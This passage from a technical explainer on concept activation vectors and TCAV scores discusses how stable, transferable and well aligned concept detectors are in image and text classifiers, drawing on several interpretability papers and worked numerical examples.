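(3, 1) − 2.236 × (0.894, −0.447) = (1, 2)
```

The user feeds (1, 2) into the remaining layers and compares the new class score with the old one. If the first photograph's gradient, (0.5, 0.2), stayed constant throughout the move, the score would fall by 0.8. If the actual drop is far from 0.8, the sensitivity predicted the effect of removing the concept poorly. She should also move the activation equally far in several random directions, since any large enough move may change the score.

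*Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) uses a similar test to compare ways of computing a concept vector. It shifts activations of one concept along the vector until the network classifies them as another concept, and measures how far they had to move. The paper's own vectors needed smaller shifts than CAVs did. But the test used activations near the boundary, which were also used to build those vectors, and the paper says the vectors may have overfitted to them.

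Changing an activation may produce one that no real picture would. The other kind of test changes the picture itself, as OCCAM does when it erases a concept. Tětková and colleagues also mention CaCE (Causal Concept Effect), which investigates the causal effect of a concept's presence or absence. Editing the picture tests the whole network, and the result does not depend on a CAV. However, erasing an apple may leave an odd-looking patch that itself lowers the score. Erasing an equally large area elsewhere in the picture is a useful control.

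A network's sensitivity to a concept can agree with its use of that concept. In the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, the TCAV scores fairly closely matched the results of removing the captions. That experiment had only three classes and two clearly different sources of information, so other networks may behave differently. TCAV takes little enough computation to screen dozens of concepts, and users can then test the few that matter to their conclusion by intervening on them.

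### The missing class-level test

Tětková and colleagues say they focus more on the existence and stability of the detectors than on "the specific explanations". They do not evaluate TCAV scores for any class, so their results cannot show whether graph-based concepts correctly explain a classifier's decisions.

The text models classify emotions, and nobody knows what the right TCAV score for "sport" and "joy" would be. A classifier that sorts news articles by topic would have been more suitable, because "sport", but not "fruit", should raise the score for the sports section.

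Testing would have been easier with the image models, because the ImageNet classes include minivans and tow trucks. The group could have checked whether "motor vehicle" influences those classes more than "fruit" does. It could also have calculated TCAV scores for "bicycle" or "cat" twice, once with pictures from Wikimedia Commons and once with hand-labelled pictures from Pascal VOC. The vectors from the two sources differed noticeably, and comparing the scores would have shown whether that difference changes the explanation a user receives.

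## Checking that the result does not depend on the sample

A user who collects new pictures and repeats the procedure will get a somewhat different CAV, and perhaps a different TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a score can be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. For the fruit-bowl network, that difference would change the conclusion from "apples raise the score" to "apples have no consistent effect". The result may depend on how many examples she uses, which random pictures serve as negatives, and where the pictures come from, and she can test each separately.

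### How many examples a detector needs

Tětková and colleagues trained detectors with 30, 50, 200 and 1,000 positive examples per concept and measured their accuracy at every layer of data2vec. With 30 or 50 examples, accuracy was fairly low, and for some concepts it varied a lot from layer to layer. With 200 or more, it was higher and steadier, and it was best with 1,000. Accuracy was lower in early layers at every sample size. The other models showed similar trends.

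Some of the jumping was probably measurement error. The group used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. With 30 positives and 30 negatives, this gives only 60 test results per layer. If a detector's true accuracy is 85%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about five percentage points by chance. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, the typical error is about two points.

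Many graph entries have too few pictures to reach the sample sizes that gave steadier results. Berry has 192 and tow truck has 128. When the group compared sub-concepts, it accepted any with at least 50 examples, so some of the detectors for those sub-concepts may have been as unstable as the ones in this test.

The direction can also vary even when accuracy is steady. Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples and found that larger sets generally gave steadier CAVs for images, text and tables. They add that a larger set can still represent the concept badly, for example if a thousand pictures chosen for "sport" all show football.

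A user can check her own concept by splitting her 200 apple pictures into two random halves, training a CAV on each with the same negatives, and computing the cosine similarity between the two CAVs. If the similarity is low, she needs more pictures or a narrower concept.

### Drawing the random pictures again

For sport, fruit and motor vehicle, Tětková and colleagues drew the negative set ten times and compared the resulting CAVs. These are the average cosine similarities over all layers of the pretrained models (the fine-tuned versions gave almost identical results):

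| Model | Sport | Fruit | Motor vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (text) | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| BERT (text) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| data2vec (images) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ViT (images) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The group calls these similarities high and takes them as evidence of "high robustness". That is fair relative to chance. BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Even CAVs for unrelated concepts in BERT have an average cosine of only 0.15, so 0.59 is high enough to tell a "sport" vector from a "fruit" vector.

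For scoring, though, the user needs the direction itself, and 0.59 corresponds to an angle of about 54 degrees. Even 0.86 is an angle of about 31 degrees. We can estimate how much of each vector comes from the particular negative set by treating it as a sum:

```
CAV from one negative set   =  shared part + part due to that set
cosine between two CAVs     ≈  shared² / (shared² + own²)
```

"Shared" and "own" are the lengths of the two parts. The formula assumes that the parts due to different negative sets are perpendicular, which is roughly true of independent random directions in a space with many dimensions. A cosine of 0.59 means the negative set accounts for 41% of the vector's squared length. Averaging ten such CAVs would cut that contribution to a tenth, and two such averages would have a cosine of about 0.94.

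So a single CAV from BERT or ViT is only moderately stable, but an average of ten should be much more stable. The experiment redrew only the negative examples. If the positive examples had been redrawn too, the similarities would probably have been lower.

### How variation falls with more random examples

Wenkmann and Garreau studied this kind of variation mathematically. They kept the positive examples fixed, drew N random examples, and defined a CAV's variability as the sum of the variances of its components. Their main result is that variability falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, so using ten times as many random examples should reduce it to about a tenth.

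The reason is easiest to see for the difference of means. The average of the positives is the same in every run, so only the average of the N random examples changes:

```
variability  =  (total variance of one random activation) / N
```

The pair proved similar results for logistic regression and SVMs under further assumptions. They also tested the rule with N between 10 and 300 on image networks, language models, models that combine images and text, and a small network that predicts income from tabular data.

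Their own measurements show that the rule holds much better for some detectors than for others. To each set of results they fitted a curve of the form a/N + b, where b is the part that extra random examples don't remove. For "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" at one layer of a ResNet-50, the fitted curves give these values:

| Detector | Variability, N = 30 | Variability, N = 300 | Reduced by a factor of |
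|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.252 | 0.035 | 7.3 |
| Logistic regression | 0.357 | 0.126 | 2.8 |
| Linear SVM (hinge loss) | 0.588 | 0.498 | 1.2 |

The different detectors' vectors may not be on the same scale, so the last column is the safest comparison. Using ten times as many random pictures hardly made the vectors more consistent for the SVM, the detector that Tětková and colleagues used. One possible reason is that the software processes the SVM's training examples in random order, which adds variation. Whatever the cause, someone who uses an SVM should average the vectors from several runs rather than rely on more random pictures to make them consistent.

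### Why the TCAV score can stay noisy

A steadier CAV does not always give a steadier TCAV score. The score depends on how many photographs have a positive sensitivity. Some sensitivities are very close to zero, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip their sign.

Suppose 60 of 100 zebra photographs have a clearly positive sensitivity to "striped", 20 have a clearly negative one, and 20 have one close to zero. The TCAV score can be anything from 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the signs of the last 20. Because all 100 sensitivities depend on the same CAV, those signs often flip together, so the changes don't cancel out.

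If a photograph's sensitivity is small but not exactly zero, enough random pictures will determine its sign, but the number needed can be impractical. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.01 and typically varies by 0.1 between runs with 100 random pictures each. Reducing that variation to 0.005 means shrinking it by a factor of 20. Because the variance falls as 1/N, this takes 400 times as many pictures, or 40,000 per run.

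Averaging the scores from several independent runs works better. With s runs, the variance of the average falls as 1/s even when the individual scores stay noisy. Wenkmann and Garreau split 2,000 random pictures among different numbers of runs and found that the average score was steadier with more runs and fewer pictures in each.

Their advice therefore depends on what the user needs. For a stable vector, for instance to remove a concept from a network's activations, they recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as practical. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend many runs with a modest number of random examples each, although doubling the number of runs with the same total number of examples made the computation take about 1.5 times as long.

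Their fitted curves for logistic regression show how much the second approach can help. Suppose the user has 300 random examples and can divide them as she likes. The table gives the standard deviation of the final TCAV score:

| Runs | Random examples per run | ResNet-50, images | BERT, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.038 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.024 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.016 | 0.058 |
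| 30 | 10 | 0.013 | 0.043 |

For the BERT layer in the table, one run with all 300 examples could easily give 0.55 and another 0.7. Ten runs of 30 examples each reduce the standard deviation by more than half. The figures come from one layer of each network, and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend recalibrating the numbers for a new network or layer.

Very small runs can also bias the average score, an error that the standard deviation doesn't measure. Suppose every photograph has a true sensitivity of 0.1, so the TCAV score should be 1. If the measured sensitivity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, it will be positive about 84% of the time. With a quarter as many random pictures, the standard deviation doubles to 0.2 and the measured sensitivity is positive only 69% of the time. Averaging thousands of these smaller runs would give a very stable score of 0.69 instead of 1. It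 is therefore sensible to increase N until the average score stops changing, and only then to add runs.

Repeated runs with the same apple pictures also can't show whether other apple pictures would give a different result. A knowledge graph often supplies more positives than one run needs, so each run can use different pictures. The 1,431 apple pictures on Commons are enough for seven separate sets of 200, while a hand-collected set of 200 would have to be split into smaller ones.

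### Changing the type of detector

Tětková and colleagues also checked whether CAVs and CARs trained on the same data classify pictures the same way. In the later layers of data2vec, their classifications matched for more than 80% of the pictures. They conclude that concept-based explanations are robust to the choice between CAVs and CARs.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Detectors in those layers were about 80–90% accurate. Two detectors that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes would still agree 82% of the time, because both would be right on 81% of the pictures and both wrong on 1%. Agreement close to 80% would therefore show little more than that both detectors are fairly accurate. The comparison also covers only how the detectors sort pictures. A CAV and a CAR lead to different class scores, which the group did not compare.

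### Pictures from another source

The hardest test is to replace the source of the pictures. For bicycle, bottle, cat, potted plant and sheep, Tětková and colleagues trained one set of detectors on pictures from Wikimedia Commons and another on hand-labelled pictures from Pascal VOC. When they tested each detector on new pictures from its own source, the Commons detectors were more accurate for four of the five concepts. This is encouraging for the graph-based method, but the Commons test pictures may have been easier.

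Testing the Commons detectors on Pascal VOC pictures is more informative. The group reports these results for data2vec (the accuracies are for later layers):

| | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Commons detectors on Pascal VOC | 65–85% | 73–97% |
| Cosine similarity between Commons and Pascal VOC CAVs | 0.15–0.35 | 0.2–0.5 |

The detectors were 80–90% accurate on Commons pictures, so they transfer reasonably well, especially in the fine-tuned model. The directions of the CAVs for the same concept from the two sources match much less well. In the pretrained model, CAVs for two different fruits, both trained on Commons pictures, have an average cosine of 0.39. The CAVs for "cat" from Commons and from Pascal VOC can be less alike than that. This comparison is rough because it mixes different concepts, but it suggests that changing the source of the pictures can affect a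 vector as much as changing the concept.

The group acknowledges this variation, but in its abstract it calls explanations based on these concept sets "robust and accurate". The evidence supports this much better for the detectors' accuracy than for their directions.

### How two accurate detectors can point in different directions

A network usually represents a concept with many numbers at once, and a detector may need only some of them. Suppose an activation has two numbers and that both are 2 whenever the picture shows a cat. Most other pictures have (0, 0), but each source contains some exceptions:

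```
                      cats       most negatives    a fifth of negatives
Wikimedia Commons     (2, 2)     (0, 0)            (2, 0)
Pascal VOC            (2, 2)     (0, 0)            (0, 2)
```

On Commons, the first number is sometimes 2 when there is no cat, so a linear SVM trained there uses only the second, and its CAV is (0, 1). An SVM trained on Pascal VOC uses only the first, and its CAV is (1, 0). Each detector is perfect on its own source. On the other source, it detects every cat but also accepts a fifth of the negatives, so its accuracy is still 90%, even though the cosine similarity between the two CAVs is 0.

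The choice of direction can reverse the conclusion about a class, as with the apple detector that cancelled out brightness. If the class score's gradient is (0.3, −0.2), the Pascal VOC vector gives a sensitivity of 0.3 and the Commons vector gives −0.2.

In this example, the difference of means would have given nearly the same direction from both sources (cosine 0.98), because a few exceptions don't make it drop a number. Real sources differ in more ways than this, so their averages will differ too. Still, the comparison by Tětková and colleagues would be worth repeating with the difference of means, since some of the disagreement may come from the SVM.

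### The same problem in a scene classifier

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found even less similarity between CAVs trained on two hand-labelled datasets. They studied a ResNet18 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedroom and cornfield. For each of 32 concepts, including "sofa" and "rock", they trained one CAV on pictures from ADE20k and another on pictures from Pascal, both at the layer just before the output.

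They measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random picture with the concept higher than one without. The average AUC was 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal, but the average cosine similarity between each concept's two CAVs was only 0.087. The highest was 0.267, for "ceiling". For "sofa" it was −0.009, although both detectors had an AUC above 90%. Two random directions in this layer, which has 512 numbers, would often be about as similar as the two "sofa" vectors.

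These similarities are lower than those for Commons and Pascal VOC. This may be because many of the 32 concepts, such as "bag" and "pole", are small parts of a scene, so their surroundings influence the detector more.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that the datasets contain different kinds of pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

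This experiment did not compare TCAV scores, so it doesn't show directly that a user would get a different answer. But two other methods gave different explanations depending on the dataset. One predicts the network's output from the concepts labelled in each picture. With ADE20k, it explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, and with Pascal by plaything and road. The other method attaches concept names to individual neurons. The paper's appendix lists 123 neurons that received a label from both datasets, and for 69 of them the two labels were very different (the number in the main text is 60). One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

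They advise choosing pictures that resemble the network's training data, and suggest a way to measure the resemblance. They replaced the network's final layer and retrained it on each dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k seems to be the better source for this network. Someone with a large collection of Commons pictures could run the same test.

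### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked whether the concepts are easy enough to detect to be useful as explanations. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets and showers, "toilet" should be easier to learn than "bathroom". They trained linear detectors for the concepts and compared their performance with the network's performance on its classes, using normalised average precision. This score is higher when a detector ranks the right pictures first, and it is calculated as if all concepts and classes were equally rare.

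| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird attributes, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

For "bathroom", the five most important concepts in one explanation were all harder to learn than the class itself. The researchers argue that people should explain a class using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts. The scene classifier learned its classes by adjusting the whole network on a large dataset, while the concept detectors were linear classifiers trained on the activations of a network that had learned other classes. Using activations from a scene classifier instead made no significant difference. A network could also rely on a cue that it detects only some of the time. If it detects half of all toilets, and each detection makes it much more likely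 to output "bathroom", toilets still influence the result. A low score is therefore a reason to doubt that the network uses a concept, but doesn't rule it out.

These figures also show that a balanced test set can make a detector look more reliable than it will be in use. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the pictures with the concept and wrongly accepts 10% of the others. On equal numbers of positives and negatives, its accuracy is 90%, which is as good as most of the results from Tětková and colleagues. But if only one picture in 365 shows the concept, about 98% of the pictures it accepts will be wrong. A user who wants to know how the detector behaves on the classifier's normal inputs should test it on pictures that show the concept about as often as those inputs do.

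### Runs to report

A user who wants others to trust an explanation based on a graph concept could report the following:

1. The number of positive and negative examples, their source, the layer, the type of detector, and its accuracy on held-out examples.
2. The average TCAV score and its standard deviation over at least ten new negative sets, with the average cosine similarity between the CAVs.
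3. The same figures with new positive examples, using separate sets if the graph supplies enough and random halves if it doesn't.
4. The average score with half as many examples per run. If it changes noticeably, the runs are too small.
5. The score with another type of linear detector, such as the difference of means alongside an SVM.
6. The score with examples from a second source, the accuracy of each detector on both sources, and the cosine similarity between their CAVs.

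If the CAVs differ but the TCAV scores agree, the conclusion about the class may still hold. If the scores disagree, she should report the whole range and say which source looks more like the classifier's normal inputs.

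## Checking that the detector has found the intended concept

A detector can give much the same result with every sample and still have learned the wrong thing. Most photographs of cars also show a road. Suppose roads appear in 90% of the pictures with cars and 15% of those without. A detector that responded only to roads would classify 87.5% of a balanced test set correctly. If the user used its vector to score the class "minivan", she would be measuring the influence of roads.

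Concept alignment is the degree to which a detector captures the intended concept rather than something that merely occurs with it. Accuracy on held-out pictures does not measure this, because those pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and show the same roads.

### Detectors trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a detector can be without any examples of its concept. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object from Broden, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each kind they took these steps:

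1. Train an ordinary detector on 50 pictures that show the object and 50 that don't.
2. Run it on more pictures without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts. For "car", these false positives included roads and buildings.
3. Train a second detector with the 50 false positives as its "positive" examples and the original negatives.
4. Test both detectors on the same 100 pictures with the object and 100 without.

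The ordinary detectors averaged 81% accuracy. The detectors trained on false positives averaged 74%, although their training data included no pictures labelled as showing the object. The mean cosine similarity between each pair of vectors was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room.

The similarity of 0.62 probably overstates the problem. Step 2 picks pictures that the ordinary detector scores highly, so a detector trained on them will partly reproduce the ordinary detector's direction, whatever that detector had learned. Some false positives also resemble the concept itself. Those for "dog" suggest that the detector relied on features of living animals, which is less worrying than relying on lawns. The accuracy of 74% is the stronger finding because it shows that a detector can do well on the usual test without having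 learned the concept. It doesn't show how much of the ordinary detectors' 81% comes from backgrounds.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried subtracting the shared part:

```
corrected CAV = ordinary CAV − (cosine between the two CAVs) × false-positive CAV
```

Suppose the first number in an activation responds to car bodies and the second to roads. If the ordinary CAV is (0.8, 0.6) and the false-positive CAV is (0, 1), their cosine is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the false-positive CAV from the ordinary one gives the corrected CAV, (0.8, 0), which responds only to car bodies. The researchers generated artificial pictures that strongly activate each vector. For "car", plants and stretches of road were much less prominent after the correction. But for "dog", the subtraction might also remove features that dogs share with other animals, even though these are part of being a dog. Adding the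 false positives to the negative examples and retraining may work just as well, but the paper does not compare the two methods.

### Maps of what the detector relies on

In many image networks, a layer's activation is a grid. Each cell corresponds roughly to one part of the picture and holds one number for each of the layer's channels, which are the features it computes everywhere in the picture. A linear detector adds up contributions from all the cells, so we can calculate what each cell contributes. A concept localisation map displays these contributions on top of the picture:

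```
value of a cell = sum over channels of (weight × activation)  +  b / number of cells
```

The cell values add up to the detector's total, w · a + b. If the total for a street photograph is 2.0 and the cells that show road contribute 1.5, three quarters of the evidence for "car" comes from the road.

The maps for "car" often highlighted wheels and the road beneath them. Those for "building" often highlighted an upper corner of the picture, perhaps because sky there shows that the photograph was taken outdoors. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that looking at the highest-scoring pictures, a common way to inspect a CAV, was less useful for finding such cues. As with other saliency maps, someone has to examine the maps one picture at a time, but they know which concept each map is about and can see whether the highlighted area shows it.

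### Pooling and training on outlines

When a user flattens the grid into one long list, the detector gets a separate weight for each channel in each cell. With a 7-by-7 grid, a "shiny metal" channel gets 49 weights, so the detector could learn that shiny metal matters only in the lower left. Spatial pooling adds up each channel over the whole grid before training, so each channel gets only one weight. The detector then has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample and can't depend directly on position.

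Another remedy uses outlines of the object, which Broden supplies. A segmentation detector has to produce high values in the cells that show the car and low values elsewhere, rather than only decide whether a car is present. It therefore receives no credit for highlighting the road, but it tends to pick up textures such as shiny metal and misses some features that distinguish cars from other things. For this reason, the researchers also tried a mixed detector, whose vector is the average of an ordinary CAV and a segmentation CAV.

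Pictures from Wikimedia Commons don't come with outlines, so a user would have to draw them or get them from a segmentation program. Pooling needs no extra data, so it is the easier remedy.

### Three measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures to report beside ordinary accuracy:

- **Hard accuracy** is the detector's accuracy after the researcher replaces the background of each test picture with a random picture that doesn't contain the concept.
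- The **segmentation score** is the share of the positive values in the localisation map that fall inside the object's outline.
- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the detector reacts when the researcher changes the picture but not the concept, for instance by flipping it, removing the colour, adding noise or replacing the background.

The formula for robustness compares the CAV with the change in the activation. It gives 1 if the change is perpendicular to the CAV, and 0 if the change lies entirely along it:

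```
robustness = 1 − average of |CAV · change| / ‖change‖
```

These are the averages over five repeats, with 50 positive and 50 negative training pictures per concept:

| Detector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
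| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

With new backgrounds, the ordinary detectors were barely better than guessing. Part of the drop may come from the editing, since a pasted car has odd edges and lighting. Pasting each car onto a different road would be a useful control, because if accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be the editing and not the missing road. The best hard accuracy was only about 61%, so no detector was close to fully aligned.

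The other two measures are harder to interpret. If an object fills 16% of a picture, a map with equal values everywhere would have a segmentation score of 0.16, so the score means little unless we know how large the objects are. Robustness is close to 1 for almost any vector. A random vector in 2,000 dimensions would typically score about 0.98, because it is nearly perpendicular to any particular change. These measures are more useful for comparing detectors on the same pictures than for deciding whether one detector is good enough.

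Pooling raised accuracy, hard accuracy and background robustness for all three basic types of detector. The difference of means gives the steadiest vector when the user redraws the random pictures, but it had the lowest hard accuracy. An average includes whatever usually accompanies the concept, and one car on a beach hardly changes the average of 100 cars on roads. A user who chooses this method for its stability may therefore get a vector that mixes car and road. More examples made the ordinary and segmentation detectors more accurate, but not the difference of means.

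A poorly aligned vector can still give a broadly sensible explanation. The group calculated TCAV scores for "dog" and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 117 of which are dog breeds. A step towards "dog" raised the class's output about 70% of the time for the breeds and close to 50% of the time for most other classes. This pattern held for every type of detector. But at several late layers, the breeds' scores were not clearly higher than those of other classes, even though detectors generally become more accurate in later layers. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone can therefore lead to a worse explanation.

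### Differences between layers

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes three properties of CAVs that can mislead a user even when accuracy is high. The researchers studied these properties in networks trained on ImageNet and on Elements, a set of artificial pictures of coloured and patterned shapes. Researchers define the classes in Elements themselves, so they know which concepts each class depends on.

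One property is that CAVs for the same concept at different layers are not equivalent. Suppose f is the part of the network that turns activations at an early layer into activations at a later one. The two CAVs, v₁ and v₂, would have the same effect if this were true for every input:

```
f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂
```

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be a linear function, possibly plus a function that repeats every v₁. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. For example, many layers replace negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of −3 then leaves the output at 0, but adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the output from 3 to 4, so no single v₂ matches the change in both cases.

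CAVs at different layers capture different versions of the concept. In pictures generated from CAVs for "car", early layers gave box-like shapes and later layers gave recognisable parts of cars. The concept's effect on class scores can also differ between layers. Detectors for "striped" were over 96% accurate at every layer tested, but stripes raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" at the last of those layers and had no clear effect at earlier ones.

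To test for this, the user trains CAVs at several layers and counts how many of the TCAV scores are above the average score for random CAVs:

```
layer consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random average) − 1|
```

If six of eight layers are above it and two below, the result is 0.5, compared with 1 if all eight agree. The average for 96 combinations of concept and class on ImageNet was 0.87, so most conclusions about the direction of an effect held across layers. However, 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less, so their conclusions depended heavily on which layer the user chose.

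### Overlap with related concepts

A CAV can also represent several concepts at once, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They made a version of Elements in which triangles could be any colour but no other shape could be red. In a network trained on these pictures, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were somewhat similar. "Red" then had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on pattern and shape. A user who saw only this score would have concluded that the network used colour to recognise the class. It probably didn't, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles.

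Computing the cosine similarity between the CAV and those of related concepts can show whether any pair is more alike than it should be. On ImageNet, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The similarity to "hedge" was surprising, but many of the example pictures showed hedges beside a path or road. A knowledge graph can help choose which concepts to compare, though for "sidewalk" it is more likely to list other kinds of path than hedges.

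If two CAVs are similar, the user can run one concept's detector on pictures that show only the other concept. For example, she can run the "red" detector on blue triangles. If it often classifies them as red, she can't attribute the TCAV score to "red" alone.

### Dependence on position

CAVs can also depend on where the concept appears. If all the example pictures show stripes on the left, the CAV represents stripes on the left. One class in Nicolson and colleagues' Elements dataset is striped triangles on the left side of the picture. CAVs for "stripes on the left" had high TCAV scores for this class, while those for "stripes on the right" often had no significant effect.

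To check for this in a network whose activations form a grid, the user puts the CAV's weights back into the grid and calculates their length in each cell:

```
length in a cell = √(sum over channels of weight²)
```

If the lengths are much greater in some cells than in others, the CAV depends on position. She should average the lengths over many CAVs, because a single CAV can look uneven by chance. For "striped" on ImageNet, individual CAVs had uneven patterns, but the average over 30 was nearly uniform. Randomly flipping the example pictures can reduce a bias towards one side.

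The length map doesn't work for transformers, including all four models in the study by Tětková and colleagues. A user can instead train one detector on pictures with the concept on the left and another on pictures with it on the right, then compare their TCAV scores. In preliminary results for a ViT, the scores differed by position, but less than for a ResNet50. Position matters for pictures from Commons because many have the object in the centre, so a detector trained on them may partly learn "something in the middle of the picture".

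### A skin-cancer example

Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a ResNet50 they had trained to recognise melanoma. The concepts were features that doctors look for, such as regular or irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels). The detectors were only 50–65% accurate when the negative examples were random skin pictures, but accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

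But with these better negatives, CAVs for opposite concepts were often the most similar. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vascular structures", and zero or less with every other CAV. The researchers decided that the CAVs did not represent the labelled concepts, so the TCAV scores should not be interpreted. This problem was not apparent from the scores, because many were consistent across layers and irregular features raised the score for melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

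The similarity arises because each detector could succeed just by recognising blood vessels, which appear in both sets of positives and in none of the negatives. To learn what makes vessels regular, a detector needs irregular ones among its negatives, just as an apple detector needs other fruits.

### Building a hard test for "apple"

Hard negatives are examples without the concept that a detector is likely to accept by mistake. For "apple", they could be other fruits or places where apples usually appear. A user could build the test like this:

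1. List apple's siblings, the other sub-concepts of fruit. *UnCommonSense*, a method for finding out what is not true of everyday things, has a useful rule for this. According to *UnCommonSense* (2022), a valid sibling shares a broader concept with the target and is not itself a kind of the target. The rule keeps pears and peaches but excludes Granny Smiths.
2. Find out what usually appears with apples, and collect pictures that show those things without apples.
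3. Collect pictures of apples without their usual surroundings, such as an apple on snow.
4. Look through the pictures from steps 1 and 2 and remove any that show an apple, whether or not they have the tag.
5. Keep all these pictures out of training, and record how many the detector accepts in each group.

For step 2, this query to the Commons service counts the other items that volunteers have tagged in pictures of apples:

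```
SELECT ?other (COUNT(?file) AS ?n) WHERE {
  ?file wdt:P180 wd:Q89 ;
        wdt:P180 ?other .
  FILTER(?other != wd:Q89)
}
GROUP BY ?other ORDER BY DESC(?n)
```

If the list includes trees, baskets and tables, the user collects pictures of those. For step 3, she can start with pictures that have the tag "apple" but none of the objects that commonly appear with apples.

Suppose she tests two detectors and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

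| Test pictures | Detector A accepts | Detector B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Apples in their usual surroundings | 92% | 88% |
| Random pictures | 6% | 5% |
| Pears, peaches and plums | 71% | 14% |
| Orchards and baskets without apples | 30% | 12% |
| Apples in unusual places | 85% | 80% |

On the usual test, which includes only the top two rows, detector A is 93% accurate and detector B 91.5%. But A also accepts most other fruits, so it is closer to a fruit detector than an apple detector. A user who wants to know whether apples in particular influence "fruit bowl" should use B.

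She could improve A by adding siblings to its negative examples, but she would then need different siblings for the test. If she uses pears and oranges as negative examples, she can test A on peaches and plums. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues make the same point about altered pictures, which stop being a useful test once the detector has trained on the same alterations.

For a text model, sentences about pears and peaches can serve as siblings. The graph also supplies hard negatives that pictures lack, such as sentences about the company Apple (Q312), which use the word "apple" with a different meaning. A detector that accepts these sentences has probably learned to recognise the word rather than the fruit.

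### Published tests with siblings

There appears to be no published test of CAVs that uses sibling concepts from a knowledge graph. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest hard negatives for future work, but to improve training rather than to test CAVs.

*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) comes closest to this check by testing whether a proposed label fits a single neuron. A language model lists siblings of the label and writes captions for them, and an image generator turns the captions into pictures. The score is the share of picture pairs in which the neuron responds more strongly to the labelled concept than to a sibling.

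They explain the need for siblings with a neuron that responds to golden retrievers. Suppose someone wrongly labels it "Pembroke", a breed of corgi. If all the negatives show animals other than dogs, the wrong label may score about as well as the right one, because the neuron responds weakly to all those animals. Pictures of the siblings, which here are other dog breeds, can reveal the mistake. The same score would work for a concept detector if its output replaced the neuron's response. Taking the siblings from a knowledge graph would make the list easier to check and reproduce, and using photographs would avoid the risk that the image generator draws the wrong breed.

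Researchers already use WordNet siblings to test language models and image generators. *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* (2024) pairs words such as "raven" and "crow" to check whether a model represents "a raven is a bird" or only the similarity of the two words. *COMPS* (2022) tests whether language models attribute a property to the right things, such as stripes to zebras rather than to a similar animal without them, chosen using WordNet. *Do I look like a `cat.n.01` to you?* (2025) measures how much better a generated image fits its intended concept than that concept's siblings. These examples suggest that a sibling test for CAVs would be practical.

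### What high accuracy indicates

Tětková and colleagues write that the relatively high accuracy of their detectors "indicates well-defined concepts and concept data". The accuracy shows that the examples of a concept share something that the network represents and most random pictures lack, but this is not necessarily the intended concept. For "fruit", it could be fruit, food in general, or small objects photographed up close. The test could not distinguish these because all the negatives were random.

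Testing the Commons detectors on Pascal VOC rules out some alternatives, such as a detector having learned a style of photograph found only on Commons. It doesn't rule out cues common to both collections. Sheep usually stand on grass in both, so a detector that had learned grass instead of sheep would still transfer well. CARs have the same problem, since a curved region can enclose activations for grass as easily as a flat boundary can separate them.

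Low accuracy is more informative than high accuracy, which only means that the concept has passed the easiest test. Low accuracy gives the user good reason to redefine or drop the concept.

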